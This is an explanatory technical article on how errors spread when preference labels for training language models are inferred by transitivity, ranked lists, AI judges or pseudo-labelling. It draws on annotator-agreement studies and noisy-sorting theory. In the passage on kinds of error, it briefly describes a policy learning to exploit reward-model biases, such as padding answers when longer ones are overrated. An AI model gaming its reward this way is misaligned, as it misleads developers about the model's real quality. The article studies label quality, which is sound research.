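# Error Propagation When Training Labels Are Inferred Rather Than Given by Humans

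## Direct and inferred labels, and how one wrong judgment can spread

In machine learning, a label is a record attached to a training example that marks what counts as right, or as better, for that example. Human annotators used to write most labels for language models by hand. Developers now also produce labels in bulk by deducing them from other labels or having a model generate them, without asking a person about each example. This saves a great deal of money, but it can also spread mistakes. If a person mislabels one example and a rule or a model derives further labels from that record, the mistake can turn up in many places, each time looking like new evidence.

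Much of the research concerns preference labels, which record that one of two outputs is better than the other, such as the better of two answers to a question. A direct label is one that a human gave for the exact example it is attached to. An inferred label comes from a rule or a model, without a human judging that example.

### How preference labels train a model

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one, often by rating the preference on a graded scale that developers later reduce to a plain choice. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found comparisons easier than absolute scores and varied less when making them, partly because they didn't have to keep a fixed scale in mind. But Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning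 from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a model that gives any output a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores, r(A) and r(B):

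P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

An output has a 50% chance of being chosen over another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and a 95% chance if it leads by three. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the gap matters. Training minimises the average of −log P over the recorded choices, which pushes up the score of each chosen output relative to its rejected partner. The formula allows for the lower-scored output sometimes being chosen when two outputs are similar in quality, but it has no term for an annotator who always errs in the same direction.

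The reward model then scores outputs in the annotator's place. The policy, which is the model developers want to improve, produces these outputs, and training shifts it toward those that score well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this arrangement is already a form of learning from partly labelled data, since the policy also learns from behaviour that no human has labelled. Errors in the human labels therefore also affect the scores of outputs that no annotator compared.

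### Why developers infer labels

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described using human feedback directly as the reward as "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Its solution was to learn a reward model from human comparisons.

With language models, the comparisons became the expensive part. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than one cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Teams throw away a good part of the early batches.

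The price gap becomes decisive when many labels are needed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on 26 million preference pairs. Human labels for those pairs would cost $26 million at $1 each, while labels at one cent each would cost $260,000. The team used human annotators in a first stage of roughly one million pairs, but not in the large-scale stage that followed. Feedback efficiency measures such savings as the number of preference labels obtained per human answer, whether or not those labels are correct.

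### Four routes to an inferred label

Transitive closure adds every comparison implied by the ones collected. If A beats B and B beats C, the developer records that A beats C without asking anyone. Bewley and colleagues represent preference labels as a directed graph in which outputs are points and labels are arrows. Closure adds an arrow wherever a chain of arrows already connects two points. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gets its labels from ranked lists. Its lists averaged about nine groups, compared with fewer than three for a rival method called SeqRank. Nine ordered groups imply 36 pairwise orderings between groups.

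A developer can also start from a ranking predicted by a model, which scores a set of outputs and orders them by score. The developer then takes pairs from that ranking or uses it to decide which comparisons to pay for. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 rated the answers, and each pair matched the top-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The error that matters here is dislocation, the distance between an item's place in a computed ranking and its true place. If an answer belongs at the bottom but is ranked at the top, every pair containing it is wrong.

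In AI feedback, also called RLAIF, the preference labels or rewards come from a judge, which is a language model asked to compare, score or check outputs. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF with its Constitutional AI method, in which the judge receives a prompt, two answers and a principle from a written list, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. No human decides any individual label, so the errors reflect the judge's biases, such as a preference for its own outputs.

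Finally, labels can spread from labelled examples to unlabelled ones. Developers train a model on the labelled examples, use it to predict labels for the rest, and then train on those predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were true. Liu and colleagues used a similar technique on public pairs whose existing labels were of uncertain quality. They kept a label without further checks if their reward model gave the recorded winner the higher score. Otherwise, a group of language models chose the label, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt. A small set of human judgments, right or wrong, thus influenced the labels of millions of pairs.

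### What to ask of every route

For each of these routes, we can ask what share of the labels is wrong, how many wrong labels one wrong judgment causes, and whether the errors are random or systematic.

The share of human judgments that are wrong is not enough to tell how many training labels are wrong. Suppose three responses have the true order C, A, B, from best to worst. An annotator says that A beats B, which is right, and that B beats C, which is wrong. Transitive closure then adds the label that A beats C, which is also wrong. The annotator made one mistake in two judgments, and two of the three resulting labels are wrong.

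The resulting labels are also consistent with each other, even though their order, A, B, C, puts the best answer last. If the developer had asked about A and C, an accurate annotator would have picked C, and the three judgments would have formed a cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A. Assuming a true order exists, a cycle proves that at least one judgment is wrong. Inferring the label for A and C from the other two prevents a cycle, so the developer doesn't get that warning.

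A reward model trained on the two human labels alone would already tend to score A above C, because it scores all items on a single scale. Closure is therefore only partly responsible for the error, but recording the inferred label gives the mistake extra weight, which a later, correct answer about A and C then has to overcome. How far a mistake spreads depends on the true positions of the misjudged items. If the true order were A, C, B, the same two human answers would still yield the label "A beats C", which would be correct even though "B beats C" was wrong.

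The original error can come from a software bug rather than a human judgment. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the ratings changed which response was preferred in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. A random error, such as a slip of the mouse, does not depend on the content of the output. A systematic error is tied to some property of the output, such as its length or format, so it recurs. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors do not. An exploitable error is a systematic error that favours the policy and that the policy can learn to trigger, for example by padding its answers when the reward model overrates long ones. A persistent error is a wrong comparison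 that comes out the same way every time, so repeating the comparison does not correct it.

### How reliable direct labels are

Inferred labels are either derived from human labels or judged against them, so they depend on how good the human labels are. Developers can rarely check a preference label against the truth, so researchers instead measure how often annotators agree, which varies a great deal with the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether a response violated a given rule and agreed in 88.9% of 90 cases. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared two answers to each of 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and agreed nearly 80% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed only 56.0% of the time.

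Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the error rate if we assume that every pair has a right answer and each annotator misses it independently with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so agreement of 88.9% means about 6% of labels are wrong, and 56.0% means about 33%. This estimate is too low if annotators share a bias, and it counts differences in taste as errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates annotators' mistakes from preference ambiguity for this reason, since a detailed answer may suit one user and seem too long to another. A label on such a pair records one person's taste, and inferring other labels from it applies that taste to other pairs as though it were a fact.

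Asking the same person twice removes the effect of differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants return after three days and repeat 75 comparisons of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If errors are independent and equally likely in both rounds, the overall figure implies that about one label in five departs from the person's own settled preference. Ten people is a very small sample, but the gap between strong and slight preferences is a reason for caution when reducing both to a plain "A beats B" and drawing inferences from it.

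Published datasets often show much higher agreement, partly because their makers remove disagreement before they measure it. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They collected three to five annotations per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included keeping the three closest of up to five annotations. Keeping the closest three of five would raise agreement even among people answering at random, so an auditor should ask for the agreement figure from before filtering.

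However, annotators' working conditions affect how useful their labels are. Liu and colleagues gave the same annotators three comparable sets of response pairs. Labels based only on the conversation and the two responses raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had machine-written notes on what each pair called for, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol that allowed search engines and AI assistants.

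Wu found that asking annotators to justify their choices is a weak check on their labels. On some trials, Wu showed 50 annotators the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, and some defended the rejected answer on its supposed merits. A fluent justification is therefore poor evidence that a label is right, although the 91% figure does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong. The same annotators agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators reported for the dataset.

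Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators' inconsistency is not all random error, which averaging over more annotators would largely repair. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another, rating harmfulness, gave 100 to one wording of a request to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent wording. Ghafouri and colleagues then compared how much each annotator's harm ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied overall. The less consistent half of the annotators were more permissive, rating content 13.2 points less harmful on average on a 100-point scale.

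According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but this figure may combine two results. In the appendix's simulation, which uses five annotators per prompt, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent annotators take part and 11 flip when only the less consistent do. If the figure includes both, removing inconsistent annotators flips about 11% of prompts. The consistency measure is also debatable, since prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, and a careful annotator would rate them differently. No outside standard shows that the stricter verdicts are correct, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

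Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-made data is the reverse. On harm judgments, at least, the human noise seems to be biased in one direction, and any rule that extends those labels to new prompts will extend the bias too. Developers cannot easily screen out inconsistent labelers when they recruit, because demographic and psychological traits explained little to none of the variation in consistency. To detect inconsistency, they have to ask the same people some of the questions twice.

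## Filling in missing comparisons by transitivity

Transitive closure produces extra labels only when comparisons share items. If annotators judge pairs drawn at random from a large pool, most items appear only once and no further labels can be inferred from the answers. Two published procedures avoid this by choosing each comparison so that it shares an item with an earlier one. Both come from robotics, where the items are short recordings of a robot's movements, usually simulated, and the labels train a reward model for the policy that controls the robot.

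### Two ways to get more labels per answer

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the simpler procedure, SeqRank. In its sequential version, an annotator compares each new item with the one just before it. As long as the items keep getting better, or keep getting worse, transitivity gives the order of every pair in the run. If four items get steadily worse, for example, three answers yield six labels. This stops working when the direction changes, because if B beats both A and C, we still don't know whether A beats C.

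Hwang and colleagues calculate an average feedback efficiency of 1.392 for this version, assuming the items arrive in random order. Two items k steps apart get a label only if the sequence from one to the other steadily rises or falls, which happens with probability 2/(k+1)!. Summing over k gives 2(e − 2), or about 1.44, slightly more than their figure.

In the root version, the annotator compares each new item with the best one so far. A new item that loses adds one label. A new item that wins becomes the new best, and closure records that it beats everything already in the batch. With M items in random order, the expected number of labels is

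2 × (M − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M))

These come from M − 1 answers, so feedback efficiency approaches 2 in long batches. With ten items it is only 1.57.

The other procedure, LiRE, comes from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a ranked list and inserts each new item by binary search. The annotator compares the new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half remains, and so on until one position is left. If the annotator calls two items equal, the new item joins the other's group and the search stops. LiRE then produces a label for every pair in the list, including ties.

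By default, LiRE closes a list after 100 answers and starts another. Its experiments averaged 11.33 labels per answer, with about 47 items in each list. Ties account for much of that average, since sorting 47 items without ties could take 219 comparisons, which would give about five labels per answer.

Both procedures need fewer answers because they cover fewer items. With 500 answers, comparing separate pairs covers 1,000 items, SeqRank covers about 500, and LiRE covers about 240. LiRE therefore produces many labels about few items, and each item's position affects many of those labels.

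### How far one wrong answer spreads in SeqRank

Suppose the best item so far has beaten nine others. The annotator then compares it with a challenger that is worse than all ten and prefers the challenger by mistake. The challenger becomes the new best, and transitive closure records that it beats the old best and the nine items below it, so one wrong answer produces ten wrong labels.

The opposite mistake does much less damage. If a challenger that is better than all ten wrongly loses, only one label is wrong, and the nine correct labels it should have received are missing.

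This asymmetry makes root comparison amplify errors on average. A batch of eleven items in random order takes ten answers and yields about 16 labels. If the annotator errs with the same small probability p on every comparison, however different the items are, about 30p of those labels are wrong. An error rate of 5% among the answers then becomes 8–9% among the labels, even before a false winner affects later comparisons.

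Real annotators are more likely to confuse items of similar quality, and these mistakes do little harm here. If the challenger is truly second best and wrongly wins, only one of its ten labels is wrong, the one against the old best. Careless slips do more harm, as do systematic errors such as a preference for long answers that lets a poor one beat the best.

### How far one wrong answer spreads in a ranked list

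Suppose LiRE inserts a new item into a correctly sorted list of 15 items, numbered from 1 (worst) to 15 (best), and the new item is better than all of them. The annotator should prefer it to item 8, then to items 12, 14 and 15. If the first answer is wrong but the rest are correct, the search moves to the lower half, where the new item beats items 4, 6 and 7 and ends up just below item 8. LiRE then records the new item as worse than items 8 to 15, which makes eight wrong labels.

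A later mistake causes a smaller error because the search has already ruled out much of the list. The table compares this new item with one that belongs in the middle, between items 7 and 8. In each row, only one answer is wrong.

| Wrong answer | Wrong labels if the new item is the best | Wrong labels if it belongs between items 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Step 3 | 2 | 2 |
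| Step 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 15 | 8 |

If each answer is wrong with small probability p, the expected number of wrong labels is p times the total number of labels the answers would make wrong, counting each as the only error. For the best or worst item, this is 15p out of 15 labels, so the share of wrong labels is p, the annotator's error rate. For the item in the middle, the share is 8p/15, or about 0.53p. The average over all 16 possible positions is 0.63p.

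Closure therefore doesn't necessarily raise the average error rate, but it clusters the errors. With p at 5%, the best item has a 5% chance of receiving at least eight wrong labels out of 15. If an annotator judged the same 15 pairs separately, the chance of eight or more mistakes would be about one in five million. The clustered errors are also consistent with each other, since they all rank the same item too low.

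A single mistake can produce more wrong labels in a longer list. When the best item is inserted into a list of 127 items, a mistake at the first step gives 64 wrong labels, which is one reason to limit list length. However, an item that belongs at the top or bottom is compared with the items closest to it only in the last steps, where annotators are most likely to err and an error affects few labels.

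### Correct answers that lead to wrong labels

A misplaced item can also cause errors in placing later items. In the earlier example with a list of 15, a mistake in the first step left the best item, X, just below item 8. X is now eighth in a list of 16, and LiRE begins its next search at the eighth entry.

Suppose the next item, Y, is truly second best. The annotator correctly says that Y loses to X, so the search moves to the lower half. The annotator then correctly says that Y beats items 4, 6 and 7, so LiRE places Y directly below X. LiRE therefore records that Y loses to items 8 to 15, which makes eight of Y's 16 labels wrong. Checking the annotator's four answers about Y would not reveal these errors, because all four are correct.

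The same thing happens in SeqRank after an item wrongly becomes the best so far. In the earlier example, that item was the worst of 11. An ordinary new item will correctly beat it, and closure then labels the new item better than all 11. If the new item belongs in the middle of the original ten, five of those labels are wrong. SeqRank then compares later items with this one instead of the true best, so it can keep adding wrong labels until an item arrives that is better than everything before it.

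Ties can cause wrong labels even when the annotator makes no mistakes. LiRE's experiments treated two recordings as equal if their true scores differed by less than 12.5 points on a scale from 0 to 250. If three recordings have scores of 100, 110 and 120, the annotator correctly calls the first two equal and the last two equal, so all three can end up in one group. LiRE then records a tie between the first and third, although by its own rule the third is better. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* notes that decision theorists have long studied such orderings, called semiorders, in which indifference need not be transitive. Treating "too close to call" as "equal" carries the same risk when people compare written answers.

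### What the experiments tested

Hwang and colleagues compared SeqRank with independent pairs on 11 simulated tasks, giving each method the same number of answers. A program supplied the answers from the true reward, so none were wrong. On six tasks with a robot arm, the average success rate was 65.7% with independent pairs, 66.5% with sequential comparison and 82.1% with root comparison. On five movement tasks, sequential comparison raised the average reward by 10.3% and root comparison by 29.0%. Nearly two thirds of the 29.0% gain came from one task, making a four-legged robot walk, where results varied widely between runs.

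Root comparison adds inferred labels, but it also changes which pairs the annotator sees, since every pair contains the best item so far. Some of the gains may therefore come from the choice of pairs rather than from the inferred labels.

A further test had 35 participants. Five trained a simulated runner from scratch with 200 answers, and root comparison beat independent pairs by 47.7%. The other 30 gave 20 answers to adjust a model that had already learned from simulated answers. On a five-point satisfaction scale, participants rated independent pairs 2.20, sequential comparison 3.00 and root comparison 3.93, and they found it convenient to compare each item with their current favourite. That convenience is an advantage, since a less tired annotator may make fewer mistakes, but neither the rewards nor the ratings measure how many inferred labels were wrong.

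The paper also asks whether labels that depend on each other can still train a reliable reward model. Its answer is a bound of roughly this form, which holds with high probability:

true error ≤ training error + C × √((d + 1) / S)

Here S is the number of labels, d is the largest number of other labels that any one label depends on, and C depends on the batch size and the required confidence. Closure increases S, which tightens the bound, but it also increases d, which loosens it. For root comparison the two effects roughly cancel, so as training rounds accumulate, the bound shrinks at the same rate as it does for independent pairs. For sequential comparison it shrinks somewhat more slowly. Doubling the number of labels by inference is therefore not equivalent to doubling the number of independent judgments. The proof assumes that every answer matches the true reward, so it accounts for dependence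 between labels but not for mistakes in them.

LiRE's experiments did include mistakes, flipping each simulated answer with a probability between 0 and 30% and turning ties into a preference for one side or the other with the same total probability. With these mistakes, LiRE's success rate fell less than that of independent pairs. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% of answers flipped still exceeded the 70.2% success rate of independent pairs with none flipped.

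This is good evidence that closure can tolerate many random errors, and it fits the arithmetic above, in which the average share of wrong labels did not exceed the annotator's error rate. But both methods in that test used an unusual reward model. Instead of the Bradley–Terry formula, it set the chance of preferring A to B to r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)), with all scores positive. With 500 error-free answers on eight tasks, ranked lists raised the average success rate from 53.7% to 74.8% under this formula, but only from 40.4% to 45.9% under Bradley–Terry. Training the reward model for much longer brought the Bradley–Terry figures to 56.7% without ranked lists and 74.6% with them, so ranked lists can help there too, but the noise test did not cover that case.

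Longer lists also did better when the answers were error-free. On the lever task, one list built from all 500 answers gave a success rate of 99.3%, compared with 95.7% for five lists of 100 answers. Shorter lists may do better when some answers are wrong. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on comparisons ranked by strength of preference, and shuffled some of the strength values. With 50% of the values shuffled, its standard method did worse than the baseline, while a version with rankings of only two comparisons was much more robust. These rankings order preferences by strength rather than ordering the items themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about LiRE.

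The LiRE paper also reports a test with real human answers, but one of its authors gave all of them, 200 for each method on one button-pressing task. LiRE succeeded 90.7% of the time, SeqRank 74.1% and independent pairs 43.3%.

None of these tests includes systematic errors. When a random error occurs early in the search, later correct judgments may limit the damage, as they do for an item that belongs in the middle. An annotator who always favours long answers does not correct the error in this way. If the new item is the longest but truly the worst, it wins all four comparisons in the list of 15 and receives 15 wrong labels, whereas four independent pairs would have produced only four.

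The tests also leave out language models, for which the savings would usually be smaller. Responses to different prompts are not directly comparable, so each prompt needs its own list. Sorting four responses to one prompt takes up to five human comparisons and yields six labels, or 1.2 per comparison. Sorting eight takes up to 17 comparisons and yields 28 labels, or about 1.6 per comparison. The 11 labels per comparison in LiRE's experiments depended on long lists and many ties.

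### What closure does to contradictory answers

With SeqRank and LiRE, annotators compare only pairs whose order cannot already be inferred, so their answers within a batch or list cannot contradict each other. Contradictions appear only when developers apply transitive closure to comparisons that were not chosen this way.

Suppose annotators correctly judge that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on down to item 10, but someone then wrongly judges that item 10 beats item 1. The ten judgments now form a cycle, so a chain of judgments leads from every item to every other. Transitive closure records all 45 pairs in both directions, giving 90 labels, half of them wrong. These labels give a reward model no basis for scoring any item above another, even though nine of the ten original judgments were correct.

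Developers should therefore look for cycles before they apply closure. But the number of cycles is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example with 102 items in perfect order except for one reversed pair. That reversal creates one three-item cycle if the two items are two places apart, and 100 such cycles if they are at opposite ends of the order.

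### Are human preferences transitive?

A cycle proves that an answer is wrong only if a true order exists. Since 1969, psychologists have disputed whether people's preferences have such an order. That year, Amos Tversky presented people with pairs of gambles and reported that some people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. If preferences really are cyclic, transitive closure creates false labels from honest answers.

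Regenwetter and colleagues argue that most such evidence doesn't distinguish circular preferences from changing ones. In their example, an adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks the location closest to where she has just taught. Her order of preference is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. She therefore chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Her combined choices look circular, but her preferences on any given day are transitive.

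Transitive closure can also produce a false label when it combines answers from different people. Suppose one of three annotators says that A beats B, and another says that B beats C. Closure adds that A beats C, even if two of the three prefer C to A and no one made a mistake. It is therefore safer to apply closure to one person's answers at a time, ideally from one session.

Regenwetter and colleagues test for changing preferences with a simple condition. If every choice follows some transitive order, even one that varies from moment to moment, then

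P(A beats C) ≥ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − 1

Agreement on the human-labeled pairs also guarantees a minimum level of agreement with the inferred label. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% must prefer A to C. Each further link at 90% lowers this minimum by ten percentage points, so a chain of five links guarantees only 50%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an inferred label can be more reliable than the comparisons behind it. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A beats C about 99% of the time, because the score gaps add up. A longer chain of inferences therefore makes a label more trustworthy when annotators agree on quality but make mistakes, though it may not when they disagree because they want different things.

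When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their condition to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, they found violations only about as often as chance would produce. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum agreed that the evidence against transitivity was "underwhelming" but showed that the test can miss intransitive choices. Suppose someone answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds and the reverse in the other 34. Every round is circular, yet the totals satisfy the condition and look almost identical to the adviser's. Birnbaum recommends examining each round's answers together and repeating questions within the round to estimate the error rate.

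The dispute continued when Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected that Birnbaum's later statistical tests had unknown false-positive rates and gave results that did not replicate within the same participant. *Risky Decision Making* reports that several attempts to repeat Tversky's study did not reproduce the circular pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose majority choices were predictably circular. As the adviser's example shows, such majorities do not settle whether the underlying preferences are circular. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments from which Butler and Pogrebna concluded that some cycles were genuine rather than noise.

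Circular preferences seem uncommon enough that they don't rule out closure, though much of this evidence concerns gambles, not essays or computer code. People judging text may weigh accuracy in one pair and tone in the next, which can make their preferences circular. An AI judge that did the same would cause the same problem. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively scarce, but recommends reporting an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking built from pairs. Calculating this ratio for SeqRank or LiRE would require collecting answers for some pairs whose order the procedure has already inferred.

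### When every inferred label is right

Even correct inferred labels can change what a model learns. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. One of these, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), scores each output by the logarithm of its probability under the policy, measured relative to the starting model. It pushes the gap between the two scores in every pair towards a fixed target, 1/τ, where the developer chooses τ.

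When IPO trains only on neighbouring pairs from n outputs in a known order, it can meet its target gap of 1/τ exactly for each pair, so the best and worst outputs end up (n − 1)/τ apart. Adding every pair that transitivity implies also sets a target of 1/τ for the gap between the best and worst outputs. IPO cannot meet all the targets at once, and the compromise leaves the best and worst outputs only 2(n − 1)/(nτ) apart. With ten outputs, the distance falls from 9/τ to 1.8/τ.

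The order stays correct, but the additional evidence that the best output beats the worst has brought their scores closer together when, as Fisch and colleagues point out, it should have moved them further apart. A developer could offset this by lowering τ, but the right correction depends on the number of answers, so no single value works when that number varies across prompts.

The effect of adding an implied pair depends on the training method. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used method built on the Bradley–Terry model. Fisch and colleagues also tested a version of DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a simulation with three outputs, adding the implied pair barely changed the resulting policy.

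The LiRE paper presents the added pairs as a benefit because they let the reward model learn how strong each preference is. If C beats B and B beats A, it does follow that C's lead over A is larger than its lead over B. But the labels are the same whether C is far better than B or barely better, so the added pairs cannot show how large the differences are.

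## What sorting theory says about unreliable comparisons

SeqRank and LiRE treat each answer as correct and never recheck it. Research on sorting with unreliable comparisons shows how much damage a more careful procedure could avoid. The results depend mainly on whether repeating a comparison can give a different answer.

Fresh errors occur with probability p on every comparison, independently of earlier answers about the same pair. When errors are persistent, the first answer about a pair is wrong with probability p, and repeating the comparison always gives the same answer. Careless clicks are close to fresh errors. A mistaken belief about medicine causes persistent errors, because an annotator who holds it will misjudge the same pair of medical answers every time.

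If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and errors are fresh (independent each time the comparison is repeated), a majority of three answers is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. If errors are persistent, repeating the comparison gives the same answer, so a majority of five is still wrong 20% of the time.

A developer cannot tell from the average error rate whether annotators err independently or make the same mistakes. If 20% of answers are wrong, each annotator might have an independent 20% chance of error on every pair, or all of them might misjudge the same fifth of the pairs. Two annotators would agree on 68% of pairs in the first case and on every pair in the second. Voting cannot remove errors that all annotators share, and developers need some pairs with known right answers to find them.

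### Sorting with fresh errors

Sorting n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons when every answer is right, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 items. If errors are independent each time a comparison is repeated, the simplest way to handle them is to run an ordinary sorting procedure, but repeat each comparison several times and take the majority answer. When each answer has a probability p = 0.2 of being wrong, five answers per comparison would leave nearly 600 of the 10,000 comparisons wrong. With 41 answers per comparison, the chance of any wrong result in the whole sort falls to about 8%, but the sort needs around 410,000 answers.

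Longer lists need more comparisons, so each vote has to be more reliable, and the number of answers per vote must grow in proportion to log n. Voting therefore takes n (log n)² answers, up to a constant factor. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) shows that if merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, repeats each comparison a fixed number of times, the chance of an error in the final order does not shrink to zero as the list grows, however large that number is.

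In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) reduced the number of comparisons to O(n log n) with a binary search that can backtrack. As in LiRE, the procedure inserts items one at a time into a sorted list. Before narrowing the search, though, it compares the new item with both ends of the current stretch of the list to check that the item belongs there. If a check fails, the search returns to the previous, wider stretch. Otherwise, another comparison decides which half to search next.

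An early wrong answer usually adds only a few steps, because later checks tend to fail until the search leaves the wrong half. Once the search reaches a single position, it repeats the check there many times, so one wrong answer near the end is unlikely to change the result.

Placing an item with a failure probability of Q takes on the order of log(n/Q) answers. If Q is somewhat below 1/n, all n insertions will probably succeed, and each will still take on the order of log n answers. Voting on each comparison takes more answers because it makes every intermediate step almost certain, when only the final position has to be.

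Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the exact constant. To sort a long list with a vanishing chance of error, the number of answers must be about

n log₂ n × [ 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ]

Gu and Xu gave a method that achieves this and proved that no method can succeed with fewer answers. I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the information in one answer, which is one bit if answers are always right and zero if they are coin tosses. Specifying the order of n items takes about n log₂ n bits, hence the term 1/I(p). The other term comes from the answers needed to confirm the order of each pair of neighbours with an error probability of about 1/n. Gu and Xu proved that the two requirements add, so the answers used to find the order do not also count towards confirming it.

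The expression in square brackets is 1.8 when 6% of answers are wrong, 2.3 at 10%, 4.4 at 20% and 14.6 at 33%. (The agreement figures from *EUDAIMONIA* and *STATe-of-Thoughts* implied error rates of about 6% and 33%.) For 1,000 items and a 20% error rate, the formula gives about 44,000 answers, roughly a ninth of the number needed for voting. The formula leaves out terms that matter for shorter lists.

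Inserting items one at a time cannot reach this minimum, because it doubles the number of comparisons needed to confirm neighbours. At a 20% error rate, the multiplier would be at least 5.3. Gu and Xu's method instead sorts a random sample of about n/log n items, uses noisy binary search to place the other items between them, and then sorts the small group in each gap.

### The limits when errors persist

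With persistent errors, no procedure can reliably recover the exact order of a long list, however many comparisons it makes. Two neighbours in the true order both rank above or below the same other items, so only comparing them directly can show which is better. That comparison is wrong with probability p, and repeating it gives the same answer.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, asked how close to the true order one can get when, for example, a single expert compares each pair of items. They studied the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the most likely order if all answers are equally reliable. For n items, with high probability, its maximum dislocation is of order log n and its total dislocation is of order n. The average item is therefore a bounded number of places from its true position, however long the list. The bound for the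 worst-placed item grows by a fixed number of places each time the list doubles.

No method can improve on these growth rates. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, proved that none can keep the maximum dislocation growing more slowly than log n with high probability, or the expected total dislocation growing more slowly than n. Their proof starts from a single pair. If two items are d ranks apart, any method puts them in the wrong order with probability at least

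½ × (p/(1 − p))^(2d − 1)

With p = 0.2, the formula gives 12.5% for neighbours and 0.8% for items two ranks apart. The exponent is the number of comparisons that could help tell the two items apart, namely the direct one and each item's comparisons with the d − 1 items between them. If the two items swap ranks and all their answers swap too, the method receives the same data, so an output that ordered the pair correctly before is now wrong. The formula comes from how likely the swapped answers are relative to the original ones.

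The same count leads to a higher minimum. Suppose someone knew the position of every item except two and had to put those two in order. They would have 2d − 1 relevant answers, each wrong with probability p, and could do no better than follow the majority. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong.

| Ranks apart | Relevant answers | 6% of answers wrong | 20% wrong | 33% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
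| 1 | 1 | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0% | 10.4% | 25.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 9 | under 0.01% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 19 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 6.1% |

Comparisons with the items in between therefore correct some of the errors that repeating a question would correct if errors were independent each time. The errors in a well-sorted list are mostly between items of nearly equal rank, although at an error rate of 33% the misordered items can be quite far apart.

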